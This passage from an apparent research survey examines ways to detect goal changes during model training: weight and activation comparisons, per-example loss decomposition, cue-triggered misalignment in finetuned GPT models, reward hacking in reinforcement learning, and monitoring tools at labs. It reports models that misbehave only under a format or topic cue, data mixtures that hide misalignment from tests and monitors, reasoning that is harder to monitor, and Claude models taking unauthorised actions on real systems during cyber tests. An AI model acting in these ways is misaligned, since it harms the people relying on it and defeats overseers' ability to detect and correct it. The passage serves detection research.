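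However, a backdoor is a triggered behaviour, and a change of goal could look quite different in the weights. The leading directions show what changed most, which may be harmless. In popular chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions for mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Changing which outcomes a model favours might require much smaller changes to the weights than adding a new mathematical ability. Another weakness is that the monitor's range moves, so after one flag it doesn't flag similar inputs.

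Fierro and Roger proposed a more targeted comparison in 2025, based on weight arithmetic. They finetune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtract the second weight change from the first to get a direction in parameter space for the behaviour. A developer can measure the cosine similarity between this direction and the weight change from a new training run. Fierro and Roger reported preliminary evidence that this can detect emergent misalignment.

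Two random directions in a model with 7 billion parameters typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00001, so a value of 0.01 is far above chance. But it could come from shared formatting or vocabulary instead of shared goals. A control run on harmless data in the same format would help rule this out. A single direction in parameter space may also miss some kinds of misalignment, just as a single activation direction can.

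### Watching what the model learns together

A weight difference shows where two checkpoints differ, but not which examples the change helped with. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, connect the two. For each example, they split the change in loss between checkpoints into contributions from different directions in parameter space. To first order, the contribution of a direction b is

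(b·∇ℓ)·(b·Δθ),

where ℓ is the loss on the example and Δθ is the change in the parameters. They also add a correction for curvature. Suppose the parameters move by 0.1 along each of two directions, and the slopes of the loss along them are −3 and 2. The contributions are −0.3 and 0.2, so the total loss falls by only 0.1, which hides most of the movement.

One method takes directions from the curvature of the loss at successive checkpoints, adds up each example's contributions along them over time, and groups examples with similar curves. In a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers, this separated the digits that need a carry. The purest group was 97% carries, compared with 51% when examples were grouped by total loss. About 36% of the groups also improved sharply after the total loss had levelled off, while grouping by total loss found no such groups.

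These are skills, but a developer might adapt the method to look for goals. The developer could add questions with known honest and dishonest answers to the examples and track their losses too. If dishonest answers became more likely while the model improved on its programming problems, and along the same direction, the developer would have a reason to investigate the training data. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not try this. Their models had at most 40 million parameters, and in the addition task they measured every example's loss every 20 training steps. Computing the directions and measuring losses this often would take far more computation in a large model.

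Kernel eigenvectors can also reveal when a network acquires a feature. In Lin's network for adding remainders, accuracy on new examples jumped between epochs 75 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The kernel's overlap with the waves for a + b rose fastest near the start of this jump. This is evidence that the kernel changes along with the algorithm, but the overlap gives little advance warning of the jump. Lin also already knew which waves to look for, whereas a developer looking for an unwanted goal would not know what its eigenvectors should look like.

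### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Some models appear safe on standard tests but behave badly when a prompt resembles their training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked the models the usual questions used to test for emergent misalignment, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

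| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The finetuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

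Common remedies hid the misalignment without removing it. After the researchers finetuned models trained on insecure code on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, the models still misbehaved when the prompt contained code-related cues. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which describes the bad behaviour as acceptable in the training prompts so that the model is less likely to learn to misbehave in general. Prompts of a similar form could then trigger misalignment, even when they had the opposite meaning.

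These cases are hard to classify as either triggered behaviour or a goal change. The cue is narrow, but once it appears, the model does things much worse than anything in its training data. A detector would therefore be more useful if it reported the range of contexts in which a model's behaviour has changed instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

Activation differences on web text would probably not reveal the misalignment in these models. Mixing in other data made the misalignment disappear from standard tests, and in Minder and colleagues' experiments it also removed most of the traces in the activations. The same mixture could therefore defeat both checks. This is still a prediction, because the two groups studied different models and datasets. Dubiński and colleagues also found the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public, so other researchers could test the prediction on that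 model.

Weight differences would contain the change even if nobody knew the cue, but the change might not be among the leading directions if most of the data taught something else. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor has another problem when the cue is ordinary. The text that sets the normal range is unlikely to contain a secret phrase, but it probably would contain questions about fish or Python, so the monitor could learn to treat the misaligned activations as normal.

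Persona vectors could detect a change of goal if the developer measures them on prompts that resemble the training prompts, where emergent misalignment is usually strongest. The developer could rewrite standard test questions to match the format and subject matter of each part of the training data. This is easy with access to the data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### When the model produces its own training data

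Reinforcement learning is harder to monitor because the model learns from its own attempts. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that when models learned to reward hack (to earn a high score without doing the task as intended), they became misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues note that some of this misalignment also came to depend on context after further training.

A developer can score every answer in a fixed dataset before training, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its answers during training, and the first reward hacks may be rare. If a model exploits a flaw in the reward in 0.1% of its attempts, a developer who samples 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of missing the exploit entirely.

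A simple model shows how quickly this can change. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be the probability that the model exploits the flaw, and let D be the extra reward for doing so. Training on average reward changes the single parameter θ at a rate proportional to

p·(1 − p)·D.

The model learns slowly at first because it rarely exploits the flaw, and each success makes the next one more likely. If p starts at 0.1% and training continues until it reaches 90%, the time divides up as follows:

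| Rise in the exploitation rate | Share of training time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 88% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% |
| 10% to 50% | 1.3% |
| 50% to 90% | 1.3% |

If the developer saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the exploitation rate would be about 1.2% at the ninth and 90% at the tenth. Comparing them would reveal the change only after it had happened. These figures are only an illustration, because real training has many parameters and optimisers that rescale small gradients could shorten the slow phase. But they suggest saving checkpoints when the exploitation rate starts to rise, as well as on a fixed schedule.

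The tangent kernel might give an earlier warning. A developer could write a few reward hacks by hand, compute the gradient that would reinforce them, and take its inner product with gradients for honest and dishonest answers to other questions. This would estimate whether learning the hacks would also make the model less honest elsewhere. The test could be run before reward hacking becomes common, though it wouldn't predict whether the model will discover the hacks.

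### What laboratories use

According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic's interpretability team wants to monitor misaligned behaviour, investigate it, and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Only the last aim requires knowing before training how the model's parameters would change.

The update gives two examples of models whose written reasoning reveals less than before. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

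One such tool is the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to automated agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data. A developer could use it on a series of checkpoints and look for descriptions that become more common. But the autoencoder learns from one model's activations, so the developer would need to check that it still reconstructs activations well at each checkpoint. Otherwise, a change in the descriptions might come from the tool rather than the model.

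Recent incidents show what such a comparison could be used for. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, for which the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to operational security failures and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

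That willingness could be a goal change, if some stage of training taught the model to value completing tasks above avoiding harm. It could also be an old tendency that became dangerous only when the model gained the skill to break into computers. Investigators can't easily tell which explanation is right by testing only the finished model. If they had earlier checkpoints, they could give each one the same choice between completing a task and avoiding harm, using only actions that every checkpoint can perform, and see when the model's choices changed.
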